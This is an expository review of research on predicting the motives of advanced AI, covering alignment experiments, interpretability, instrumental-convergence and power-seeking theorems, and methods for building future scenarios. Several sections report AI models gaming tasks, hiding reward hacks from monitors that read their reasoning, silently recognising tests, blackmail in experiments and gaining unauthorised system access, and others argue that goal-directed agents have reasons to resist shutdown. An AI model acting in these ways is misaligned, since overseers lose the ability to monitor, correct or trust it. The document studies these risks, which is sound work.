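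OpenAI had less success with documents. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a model trained on documents about misaligned AIs behaved worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AIs. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning, but their reinforcement learning used tasks designed to make the model harmless, which is an easier test than training aimed at something else. The models and documents also differed, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. A developer still cannot use them to predict with confidence what a new set of documents will do.

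The stages of training also interact. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment fine-tuning, but first trained each on documents about a different description of how it should behave. The models ended up with different values, so the same examples of good behaviour can have different effects depending on earlier training, as the theoretical arguments about training would suggest. Someone who inspected only the fine-tuning could not have told the two models apart.

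### Are there stable motives to predict?

So far this assumes that a model has motives, meaning aims that persist across situations. Mazeika and colleagues looked for them in *Utility Engineering* (2025) by asking models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checking whether a single scale of values could explain the choices. If it could, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Larger models' choices fitted such a scale better than smaller models' did, and some of the values were ones no developer would have chosen, such as valuing lives in some countries more than in others.

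Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell doubted that answers like these reveal much about the model. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), they varied how they presented questions about values and found that models' apparent preferences changed a great deal with the format. They mostly studied cultural values, but the problem affects any survey of a model. A model's choices can be consistent under one wording and still change under another. The preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found may be real patterns, but a planner should not treat them as final goals until they persist across wordings and also appear in the model's behavior.

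Another approach is to look at models' mistakes. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al., 2026), a paper written in collaboration with Anthropic, divides models' errors into bias (the same mistake on every attempt) and variance (different mistakes on different attempts). A system that competently pursued a wrong goal should show mostly bias, but the longer models spent reasoning, the more of their error came from variance. Larger models were more consistent on easy tasks but often no more consistent, or even less consistent, on hard ones. The paper concludes that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody wanted.

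That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Many of the tasks were science questions and programming problems, where a wrong answer is little evidence of the model's motives. A system can also change its methods while keeping the same aim.

There is also evidence of more purposeful behaviour. *Why do models task game?* examines cases where models do what will score well instead of what the user wanted. It varied what DeepSeek v4 Pro, a Chinese model, believed about whether anyone was overseeing it, how capable the grader was, and whether it would get points for partial success. Each belief affected whether the model gamed the task, which we would expect if it was trying to get a good grade but not if it was acting out of blind habit. Choosing circumstances in which different motives would lead to different behaviour is also a practical way to reduce the ambiguity that Armstrong and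 Mindermann described, as long as the model believes what it is told.

Present models' tendencies therefore seem too purposeful to dismiss as noise, but they depend too much on context to count as a single final goal.

### Reading motives from words and from activations

Developers who cannot predict a model's motives might still be able to read them in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, since plans to cheat often appear there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows how easily training can make this reasoning less revealing. Google analysed a small training run, separate from any model it released, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training,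 but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone monitoring this run by reading the reasoning would have missed about one hack in nine at the start and more than one in three at the end. Worse, the drop in mentions of hacking would have looked like progress. In a comparable run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the first run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

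Avoiding that mistake may not be enough. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. As models need to write out less of their reasoning, their aims will be harder to infer from what they write.

Interpretability researchers try to read a model's activations directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to do this with two copies of the model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Before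 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method showed that the model sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested, and the researchers confirmed this with independent methods. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so a plausible description still needs checking.

Studying individual neurons, the basic units of a network, can also help. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in the fine-tuned models. They also examined methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and most of these methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

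These tools have found unspoken beliefs and planted habits, neither of which is a final goal. Fully explaining a network would be a more direct way to find a final goal, but leading teams have turned to more immediate problems. Google DeepMind's team described its move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic a year later. Anthropic already uses tools that turn activations into text to monitor its models, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

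### Extending the results to a superintelligence

Failures to predict how present models behave generalize to superintelligence more readily than successes do. If experts could not foresee what 6,000 examples of bad code would do to GPT-4o, they have little reason to trust an untested forecast about a far more capable system. The main counterargument is that the science is young, and predictions might improve a great deal before anyone builds a superintelligence. Within about a year, Kutasov and colleagues found remedies for the blackmail and a likely cause (safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, so that the model fell back on how AIs behave in fiction).

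Good behaviour so far is also some evidence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned". He would find it hard to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection and what a median human would want, but would probably pick Claude. He is still very worried about future systems.

One reason for worry is scale, because Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models. They saw improvements in every Claude model they have released since, but say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale. Other results on scale are mixed. Reward hacking spread further in the larger model, and larger models had more consistent preferences, but they did not make more consistent errors on hard tasks. A planner who extended these trends could predict either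 a superintelligence with firm goals or one that fails erratically.

Training methods may also change. Heylighen's hope that models inherit human values from human text is strongest while most of their training is on such text. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* argues that heavy reinforcement learning undermines this hope. A model can learn to imitate a decent person from documents, but if it then learns by trial and error to solve problems at a level no person has reached, we shouldn't expect it to resemble a decent person who became brilliant by human means. OpenAI's experiment gives this some support, since training in reasoning erased most of what the documents had taught. But the erased lessons were bad ones, so later training will not necessarily make motives worse. New model designs could cause further trouble. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* relays a news report that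 OpenAI is using a technique called recurrent depth, which can make written reasoning a less faithful guide to what a model is doing. According to the report, this was not yet a problem in practice in GPT-6 Astra.

The change in opportunities is harder to study. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could really succeed in going rogue. Developers can check that a system follows instructions when it has no such chance, but they need to know whether it will still follow them when it does. Today's models have had few real opportunities to do great harm, so their good record is little evidence of how they would behave in such situations.

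In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, because a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to the company's own security failures, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The incidents show that a model with an ordinary task can do real damage when it gets the chance. They are not evidence that the models wanted power, because the models were doing the task they had been given. Developers can rehearse more dangerous situations in simulation, but a model that recognises the simulation may behave well only there. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so.

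## Working out what holds for almost any motive

Developers cannot yet reliably predict what a trained model will aim at, so a planner also needs claims that hold across many aims. The best known is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same instrumental goals useful.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, quotes its opening example, a chess-playing robot. Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, the robot would resist attempts to turn it off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things without being programmed to, because they would help it win games, which it can't do when turned off. Omohundro expected such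 tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves room for developers to prevent them.

### Five instrumental goals and their exceptions

Bostrom describes five goals that would be useful for a wide range of final goals, and he qualifies each. One is survival, because an agent whose goal concerns the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists. This reason is weaker for software, which can copy itself, so its goal need not depend on any one copy surviving.

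Bostrom thinks that keeping its final goal is more basic to such an agent than survival, because the work will be carried on by a copy with the same goal but not by a surviving system with a new one. The exceptions are those mentioned earlier, such as an agent that changes its goal so that others will trust its promises. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, objects more radically that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals at all. That conflicts with Häggström's argument that an agent will judge any change of goal by the goal it already has.

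Better thinking also helps with most goals, since an agent that predicts and plans well is more likely to succeed. But thinking takes time and energy, and an agent with a reliable adviser may not need much intelligence of its own. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. The incentive to become more intelligent is strongest for an agent that has open-ended goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, because it might then be able to shape the whole future.

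Better technology lets an agent get more out of the same materials, but it may not be worth the time and resources needed to develop it. Even a superintelligence with no rivals might avoid some inventions. For instance, if it was unsure of staying in control, it might not want an easy way of making weapons of mass destruction to exist.

The remaining goal is to acquire resources. Bostrom argues that even an agent with a modest final goal would often keep acquiring them. An agent that wanted to make 32 paperclips could make them and then go on using materials to check that there were 32, if it had no better use for those materials. An agent that cared only about its home planet could use matter from elsewhere to build defences for it. With advanced technology this would take few resources, because a single probe that built copies of itself could start to colonise a large part of the universe.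 An agent without that technology might need too many resources to expand, and one that started late might find that its rivals had already taken everything within reach.

An agent with these goals may still cooperate with people. A superintelligence that wanted only to calculate digits of pi would cooperate for as long as it expected cooperation to produce more digits. Bostrom warns that it would change its behaviour at once if destroying humanity would produce more. The same motive can therefore lead to cooperation or disaster, depending on how much the system needs people in a given scenario.

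### The power-seeking theorems

Bostrom does not say how wide "a wide range" of goals is. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) makes the idea more precise with a mathematical theory. Its agent moves between a finite number of states, such as the positions in a video game. The agent's reward function gives each state a number, and the agent always acts to get as much reward as possible over time. The power that a state gives the agent is, roughly, how much reward it could get from there on average across many different reward functions, so a person has more power with money and less in handcuffs.

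A small example shows why such an agent would tend to avoid shutdown. Suppose it can accept shutdown, which leads to one end state, or stay on and choose among three others. It stays forever in the end state it reaches, so only the values of the end states matter. Its goal gives the four end states the values 10, 6, 3 and 1, but nobody knows which state has which value. Shutdown has the value 10 in 6 of the 24 possible assignments. In the other 18, the agent does best by staying on. If every assignment is equally likely, the probability that staying on is best is 3/4.

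The answer is the same whenever the four values are drawn independently from the same distribution and ties are negligibly rare, because each end state is then equally likely to have the highest value.

Turner and colleagues prove a weaker result that covers much more complicated environments. Any reward function can be varied by rearranging its rewards among the states. If an agent cares about its long-run average reward and could settle in some state other than shutdown, at least as many of these rearrangements favour ending up elsewhere as favour shutdown. For example, agents with most reward functions would avoid dying immediately in Pac-Man, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's score. Dying would keep them on the "game over" screen, when they could still reach thousands of other outcomes by staying alive.

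The 3/4 in the example depends on every assignment being equally likely, which training could change. If training makes a share q of the likely goals rank shutdown highest, staying on is best with probability 1 − q, however many other end states there are. The table gives the probability that staying on is best under each assumption, with q set at 90%.

| End states the agent can choose by staying on | Every assignment equally likely | Training makes 90% of likely goals rank shutdown highest |
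|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 75% | 10% |
| 99 | 99% | 10% |

If nothing is known about an agent's goal, giving the agent more options makes it more likely to avoid shutdown. The number of options may not matter if developers know how training affects its goals. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find one that does not reward harmful power-seeking.

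They also note that their theorems are about agents that act optimally in environments with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe, and trained systems rarely act optimally. In one of their examples, the move that leads to more power is the best one with probability only 1/3, because most goals can be reached more directly. They say explicitly that they have not proved that a superintelligence would seek power, and they only conjecture that it would gather resources at other agents' expense.

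Some later theorems relax these assumptions. According to Clark's summary, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the result to many decision-makers that do not act optimally, and Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argued that an agent that learns some goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their setup is closer to how developers build AI, but a planner would still need to know which of the compatible goals training tends to produce.

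### Do random goals favour survival?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow also considers an agent with randomly selected desires, and finds three biases. The agent tends to favour choices that leave less to chance, those that preserve its desires, and those that give it more choices later. He does not find a bias towards the other goals on Bostrom's list. In a passage that Clark quotes, he concludes that we should not think it more likely than not that the agent will act to promote its own survival.

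This is consistent with the 3/4 in the example, because the answer depends on what the agent can do after it stays on. Suppose the agent can't choose among the other three end states and reaches each with equal probability. It then compares the value of shutdown with the average value of the other three. If the values are drawn from a distribution that is symmetric about its mean, either is equally likely to be higher, so staying on is best with probability 1/2. An agent with a random goal is more likely than not to prefer staying on only if doing so gives it some control over what happens next.

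Real plans to gain power usually bring both more choices and more risk. In an online discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow said that an agent is more likely to make a move that opens up further choices, because more of its possible plans begin with that move, but less likely to make it if those plans leave more to chance. He had no idea which effect would be stronger in a given decision.

Clark replies that the case for convergence does not require goals to be chosen at random. If an agent must keep working over time to achieve its goal, an early shutdown makes success less likely. An agent that regards its goal as settled therefore has a reason to make people less likely to stop it, even if that goal is human welfare. An agent with that goal would have no reason to destroy humanity, but it could still influence the few people with the authority to switch it off.

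Clark allows for exceptions. An agent that is unsure of its goal may welcome oversight because people could correct its mistakes. The argument also does not cover an agent that does not rank some pairs of outcomes, and some researchers hope to build such agents so that they will accept shutdown. Clark also concedes that an agent's behavior cannot be predicted from an incentive of unknown size. The argument is a better basis for planning than counting goals because it identifies a reason that a particular system would have, though other reasons could outweigh that one.

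### When one option gives more power than another

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) defends part of the convergence thesis. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it could give to different outcomes. If one option lets an agent do everything another would, and more, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose the first option. Free information, for example, can never leave an agent with fewer options, because the agent could always ignore it.

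Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, so it may be impossible to say which option gives more power. Tarsney proves this with an example that works for any number of outcomes above two. If there are four, an agent can either block one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

An agent that hates one outcome and likes the others equally should block that outcome, because boosting another would still leave a 1/6 chance of the one it hates. An agent that wants one outcome and does not care about the rest should boost it, because this gives a 1/2 chance of success, compared with 1/3 from blocking. So someone who knows nothing about the agent's goal cannot say whether it is more likely to block or boost.

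This difficulty mostly disappears if one option gives an agent absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because the agent could then do anything the other options allowed. Nobody is likely to have that much power, but Tarsney argues that near-absolute power would be almost as attractive. It would tempt most agents unless they expected to do very well without it or had to sacrifice a great deal to get it. In a world with many powerful actors, nobody could hope for so much power and seeking it would usually be risky, so instrumental convergence would be much less useful for predicting what agents do.

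### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help agents with many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents would seek power.
3. Many intelligent agents would seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad, another philosopher, points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The usual argument that AI could be catastrophic needs the third claim, and he argues that Turner and colleagues' theorems do not establish it. The theorems are about avoiding shutdown, and an agent that wants to be well placed to achieve its goals might be trying to save the whales.

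He also questions the method of counting end states. He considers what would happen if developers replaced the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it might count sheep. In the small example, if Dreamland had ten end states in place of the single shutdown state, staying on would be best with probability only 3/13, or about 23%. If counting end states is a sound method, developers have an easy way to make systems harmless. But if a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, the number of end states is not a good guide to what it would do.

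Thorstad's last objection is that not every rearrangement of an agent's goals is one the agent could easily have had. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could have those values reversed, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have been that person. Similarly, training might make harmless goals much more likely than harmful ones, in which case q would be high in the example.

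Thorstad is right that counting possible goals cannot show that catastrophe is likely, but this doesn't show that q is high. He takes some comfort from language models' understanding of morality. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. But knowing the right answer is weak evidence of caring about it, which is also a problem for Heylighen's argument.

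In reply to doubts about the exact probabilities, Tarsney says that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Bostrom's point about how easily a superintelligence could expand also bears on Thorstad's third claim. If taking control required very little effort, even a slight benefit would be reason enough to do it, unless the system cared about what people would lose. Thorstad stays out of the bank because of his scruples, which a system might not share. Whether convergence leads to catastrophe therefore depends partly on the system's final values, even though convergence was supposed to let planners proceed without knowing them.

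### Physical limits and falling costs

Some constraints apply to any system, whatever its goals. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists several. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a system with parts on Earth and Mars would need at least three minutes to send a message between them. Computation requires a minimum amount of energy. Building things takes time and materials, and imprecise measurements limit how well any system can predict or control the world. The limits of logic, including the halting problem, would also apply to a superintelligence.

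These limits rule out an all-powerful system but leave a great deal possible. Genewein and colleagues say these limits do not easily settle whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing. For a planner, the most useful limit may be the time experiments take. If a system can't simulate an organism or an economy accurately enough, it has to wait for the real one to respond, which could give people some warning. But a system could still do a lot of harm quickly with existing computers and factories.

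Economic trends are less certain than physical laws, but they also constrain scenarios. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year. If this continued, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. A scenario in which only one organisation can afford a given level of capability for a decade would therefore need an explanation, such as strict control of chips. The leading organisation might still keep its advantage, because its newest systems could be much more capable and need far more computing power.

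### Several competing systems

Cheaper computing makes it more plausible that several very capable systems would exist at once. Seeking power would not always bring them into conflict. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept anyone's suggestion, so each of them has absolute power over the toppings. But if agents want different things and refuse to defer to each other, one agent's power to get what it wants limits the others' power to stop it. Turner and colleagues say that nobody yet has a formal account of when power-seeking agents tend to disempower others.

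Systems with different goals might also lose less by trading than by fighting, especially if they could change their goals to make their promises trustworthy, as Bostrom suggests. This might prevent a war between AI systems, but it could also help them cooperate against people.

Competition can also favour some kinds of behaviour without changing any system's motives. Suppose two systems start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and doubles its resources each year, while the other spends some of its income on its final goal and grows by 50% a year. After ten years the first has about 95% of their combined resources. An observer who knew neither system's final goal could still predict that the one that reinvested more would dominate. This prediction assumes that growth depends on reinvestment and that no system steals from the others or joins with them to stop a rival.

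Even the number of competitors may be hard to define. Genewein and colleagues describe one possible future in which huge collectives of similar AI systems share what they learn and cooperate very closely, and another in which many specialised systems organise themselves through something like a market. Bostrom says that strategic interactions between superintelligences could substantially qualify his examples of convergence, in ways that nobody yet fully understands. Predictions about competing systems are therefore less certain than the claim that a single system with a settled, long-term goal has a reason to avoid shutdown.

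### What a scenario can take as given

Every scenario should respect the physical limits. If the system in a scenario has a settled goal that takes time to achieve, and continuing to operate would help it do so, the scenario should give it a reason to resist shutdown and changes to its goal. If it accepts shutdown anyway, the planner should be able to explain why. For example, training might have made it value shutdown highly, or it might be unsure of its goal and want people to correct it. If the system could gain near-absolute power with little effort or risk, the planner should take seriously that it would try, unless its values gave it a reason not to.

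Scenarios can differ in how strong these incentives are, what the system's final goal is, what it would sacrifice to achieve that goal, whether it has rivals, and whether it needs people's help. These differences matter a great deal for people. For example, two systems might both resist shutdown and gather resources, but one might use the resources to protect people and the other to calculate digits of pi.

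## Building a set of scenarios

Planners can start from the lists of possible outcomes that people have been publishing since the 1990s. The lists differ mainly in which feature of the future they sort by, and this affects how they classify an outcome. Suppose a superintelligence spreads through the galaxy to calculate digits of pi but leaves Earth to the people who live there. This would count as a disaster on some lists and a lucky escape on others, and at least one list would not include it.

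### Published lists of outcomes

Bostrom's track hypothesis sorts possible futures by which value prevails. In 1998 he reasoned that a superintelligence would have enough technology to make the world fit its values, and would get those values from the people who built it. An analyst could therefore list the values that influential people are fairly likely to hold when the first superintelligence arrives. Each value defines an end state, the arrangement of matter that contains as much of that value as possible. Once events start down one of these "tracks", they continue to its end state.

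This produces a short list, but like any prediction from design, it is reliable only if the builders succeed in passing on their values. Bostrom thought in 1998 that only a serious mistake would make them fail. The experiments on language models suggest that such mistakes are easy to make. No influential person wants a galaxy full of digits of pi, so the pi future is not on any track. The hypothesis also does not easily account for people who have no end state in mind, such as someone who wants later generations to choose for themselves.

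Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger sort futures by how good they are into seven classes: strong utopia, weak utopia, "pretty good", "conscious meh", "unconscious meh", weak dystopia and strong dystopia. A strong utopia achieves at least 95% of the value that the future could have had. They applied this scale to several cases, including one in which people learn to aim a superintelligence at what they would ideally want and one in which people build it without learning how to aim it. A reader objected that the first case was good by definition and the second bad. This is fair for the first case, but the second could range from just short of ideal to catastrophic.

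A scale like this focuses on the stakes of outcomes but leaves out their causes. Human extinction through nuclear war and through a superintelligence might belong in the same class, yet they need very different precautions. The scale also depends on whose idea of a good future the analyst uses. The pi future falls far short of 95% if the galaxy could have held flourishing civilisations, but someone who cares mainly about people alive today might be quite happy with it.

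Forethought's *Better Futures* splits the scale into two parts. Surviving is the probability, S, of avoiding a future with almost no value. Flourishing is the share, F, of the potential value that people achieve if they avoid such a future. The expected value of the future is roughly S × F. Making survival certain would add (1 − S) × F, and making the surviving future as good as possible would add S × (1 − F). In an extreme case where S is 99% and F is 1%, the first improvement adds 0.0001 and the second adds 0.9801, almost 10,000 times as much. If the true numbers are anything like these, a list of scenarios that separates only survival from extinction leaves out most of the possible gain in value.

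Other lists group scenarios by who holds power. In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark described twelve "aftermath" scenarios. In one, people confine a superintelligence and use it as they like. In others, it rules as a benevolent dictator, or it keeps some people alive as a zoo keeps animals, or a surveillance state prevents anyone from building it. The zoo scenario is closest to the pi future, although people in the pi future are free to run their own planet.

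*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a 2025 RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, focuses more on which countries gain. It describes eight futures for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task people can. According to a summary on geopolitic.ro (2025), in "Cold War 2" many actors develop AGI and rivals of the United States, especially China, become stronger. In "The New '90s", development is centralised and the United States pulls ahead. In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction leads the world to stop developing AGI.

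Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI*, describe a world called "Futurama", in which AI reduces poverty and does much more good than harm, and another called "AI-Dystopia", which has similar technology. Governments need to consider such differences, which a list of scenarios based only on technology would miss. But a planner who knows which country has built a superintelligence can infer little about the outcome if the system does not do what that country wants.

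*60+ Possible Futures* is a list to which readers can suggest additions. A future qualifies if it does not overlap much with the existing ones and seems to have at least a 0.01% chance of happening. The list has grown to 73 entries. In 22 of them nobody builds AGI, for reasons such as a treaty or a meteor. People build AGI in the other 51, and humanity dies out in eight of those and survives in 43. The pi future is on this list as "Far far away AI", a system that pursues its goals in a distant galaxy and interferes with people only to stop them building a competitor.

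An open list helps catch odd cases, but its entries are not mutually exclusive. "Slow take-off AI" describes how fast AI develops and "Democratic AI" describes who approves its policies, so both could come true. The number of entries of each kind also reflects what the contributors found interesting to write about, so the fact that people survive in 43 of the 51 futures with AGI is not evidence that they have an 84% chance of surviving. The full list of 73 futures is also too long to seriously test a plan against.

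### Combining dimensions

An open list includes a future only if someone thinks of it. A grid of the kind Mitchell Porter proposed in 1998 is more systematic. Each axis is one way the futures can differ, such as how fast AI develops, and the cells cover every combination of positions on the axes.

A single decision-maker may need only one dimension. Convergence Analysis gives the example of Anthropic, which considered optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how hard it is to make AI safe. The company works on techniques for making AI safer and on ways to measure how safe it is, and this research is useful in both the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, the techniques produce beneficial systems and the measurements confirm it. In the pessimistic scenario, the techniques fail, and the measurements help to convince other people that the problem may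 have no solution.

With two dimensions, planners often take two extremes of each and get four scenarios. Larger grids require shortcuts. Hua and Belfield's study of European competition law used five variables. Four of them, such as the speed of development, had three values each, and the fifth, which described the developers and how they related to each other, had six. This gave 486 combinations (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6). Hua and Belfield assessed the law against each variable separately, which reduced the task from 486 judgements to 18.

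This shortcut can hide how the variables affect each other. Convergence Analysis imagines a grid that combines the arrival date of AGI with the difficulty of making it safe. A planner who considers each variable separately might prefer AGI to arrive later and safety to be easy. But if safety is easy, AGI might do more good than harm, and the planner might want it sooner.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, kept the combinations but reduced the number of dimensions. In *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, CFG started with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI and narrowed them to nine, which it tried to make as causally independent as possible. For example, it left out job losses because they would largely follow from how autonomous AI became. It also left out a public backlash, which would matter mainly because it would make a slowdown or a treaty more likely.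 Each of the nine factors was a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations.

CFG then looked for pairs and triplets of answers that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to decisions. Discarding a single pair removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the grid, so each judgement matters a great deal. One of CFG's rules was that the United States and China would not enter an AI arms race unless AI could already automate much of AI research. That is a forecast rather than a matter of logic, because governments might well race over what they expect AI to become.

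CFG grouped the remaining scenarios into stories. Scenarios that differed in one of the factors could share a story if the difference did not change what they meant for decision-makers. This produced ten initial stories, which CFG developed year by year, the format that made the narrative scenario *AI 2027* well known. CFG considered giving the scenarios probabilities but decided against it.

### From 15 million combinations to four scenarios

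CFG's method is a version of general morphological analysis, in which experts compare values from different dimensions two at a time and rule out pairs of values that cannot occur together. This saves a great deal of work, because ruling out one pair also rules out every combination that contains it.

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) applies a variation of the method to the 14 dimensions behind the grid of 15,116,544 combinations. These include how capable AI becomes, how quickly it develops, who builds it, how countries compete and how well institutions govern it. The paper reports 47 values in total but lists 46. Four dimensions have four values each and ten have three, so there are 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ combinations.

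The values that can be combined into scenarios include a slow transition, in which powerful AI takes decades or longer to develop, and the arrival of high-level AI in under 20 years. An analyst who judged these two incompatible could rule out one combination in twelve, or about 1.26 million, at once.

Kilian and colleagues got from this grid to four scenarios as follows:

1. They asked experts and other informed people to rate each value separately. They received 79 surveys about how likely the values were and 42 about how much impact each would have on society and security. A fast transition, for example, scored 0.45 for likelihood and 0.88 for impact.
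2. They paired the values and averaged the scores in each pair.
3. They removed pairs they considered redundant or inconsistent, which left 1,120.
4. They used a clustering algorithm called k-means to group pairs with similar scores. The user tells this algorithm how many groups to make, and they settled on four.
5. They matched each value to the group where it scored highest, and wrote a story for each group.

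In "Balancing Act", countries turn inward and advanced AI takes more than 40 years to arrive. In "Accelerating Change", powerful companies in several countries compete to build moderately capable systems. In "Shadow Intelligent Networks", general intelligence arises from many AI systems communicating with one another. In "Emergence", AI capability leaps suddenly during an arms race, within 20 years and outside the West. Based on the survey scores, "Emergence" was the least likely of the four but had the greatest impact.

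The four stories are varied and short enough to use, but the arithmetic behind them is weak. In one example, Kilian and colleagues average the likelihoods of AGI (0.51) and a competitive transition (0.55) to get 0.53 for the pair. But two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone, so the likelihood of the pair can be at most 0.51. It might be much lower if the two rarely occur together, and averaging their separate ratings gives no information about that.

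The check for inconsistent pairs also seems to have been loose. The 46 values form only 981 different pairs across dimensions, so a set of 1,120 pairs must include repeats or pairs of alternative values from the same dimension.

A more basic problem is that the algorithm grouped pairs by how similar their scores were, not by whether they would make sense in the same world. This may be why "Accelerating Change" combines fierce competition with improving safety standards. Kilian and colleagues see such unusual combinations as an advantage, and they may indeed prompt an analyst to think about neglected futures. But someone still has to explain how each combination could come about.

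Convergence Analysis adds that the four scenarios summarise the survey respondents' opinions, so they predict events only as well as the respondents do. The answers are also from 2022, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. The choice of dimensions is a bigger limitation for a planner who does not know a superintelligence's values, because only one of the 14, the main technical risk, deals directly with the system's goals.

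### Fault trees and causal maps

A grid lists possible situations but doesn't show how the world would get into them. A fault tree starts with one bad outcome and works backwards through the events that could cause it. Engineers have long used fault trees to study accidents at nuclear power plants. In the tree, an AND gate means that an event occurs only if all the events below it happen, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

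Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built a tree for the case in which an AI repeatedly improves itself, becomes superintelligent, and gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world. They call the starting system a seed AI. In their model, catastrophe requires all six of these conditions:

1. It is possible for a self-improving AI to become superintelligent.
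2. People build a seed AI.
3. They fail to contain it or the systems that follow.
4. Their attempts to give it safe goals fail.
5. It does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Preventing any one of the six events prevents this kind of catastrophe, so the tree shows a planner where to intervene. Barrett and Baum add possible actions, such as review boards for risky research, and draw arrows to the events each action might influence. They divide attempts to make goals safe into three approaches, each of which can fail in five ways, either before or during self-improvement, so there are 30 separate places where encouraging safety research might help. Many branches also include a catch-all, such as "other failure", for possibilities nobody has named.

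Barrett and Baum's tree is useful even without probabilities, but they are not always sure how its parts fit together. For example, developers might take some safety measures before a system starts improving itself and others while it improves. If either set would be enough to keep the system's goals safe, both must fail for the goals to become unsafe, which calls for an AND gate. If both sets are necessary, one failure is enough, which calls for an OR gate. If each set has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of unsafe goals is 25% with an AND gate and 75% with an OR gate. Barrett and Baum sensibly label such gates "AND/OR?" to show that they are unsure about the structure of the problem as well as the numbers.

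A fault tree is less suitable for describing the full range of outcomes. Each tree explains one kind of event, so a planner would need other trees for good outcomes and for different disasters. The conditions in a tree are also either true or false. The model therefore treats a superintelligence's goals as safe or unsafe, and cannot distinguish a system that ignores people from one that gives their welfare a little weight.

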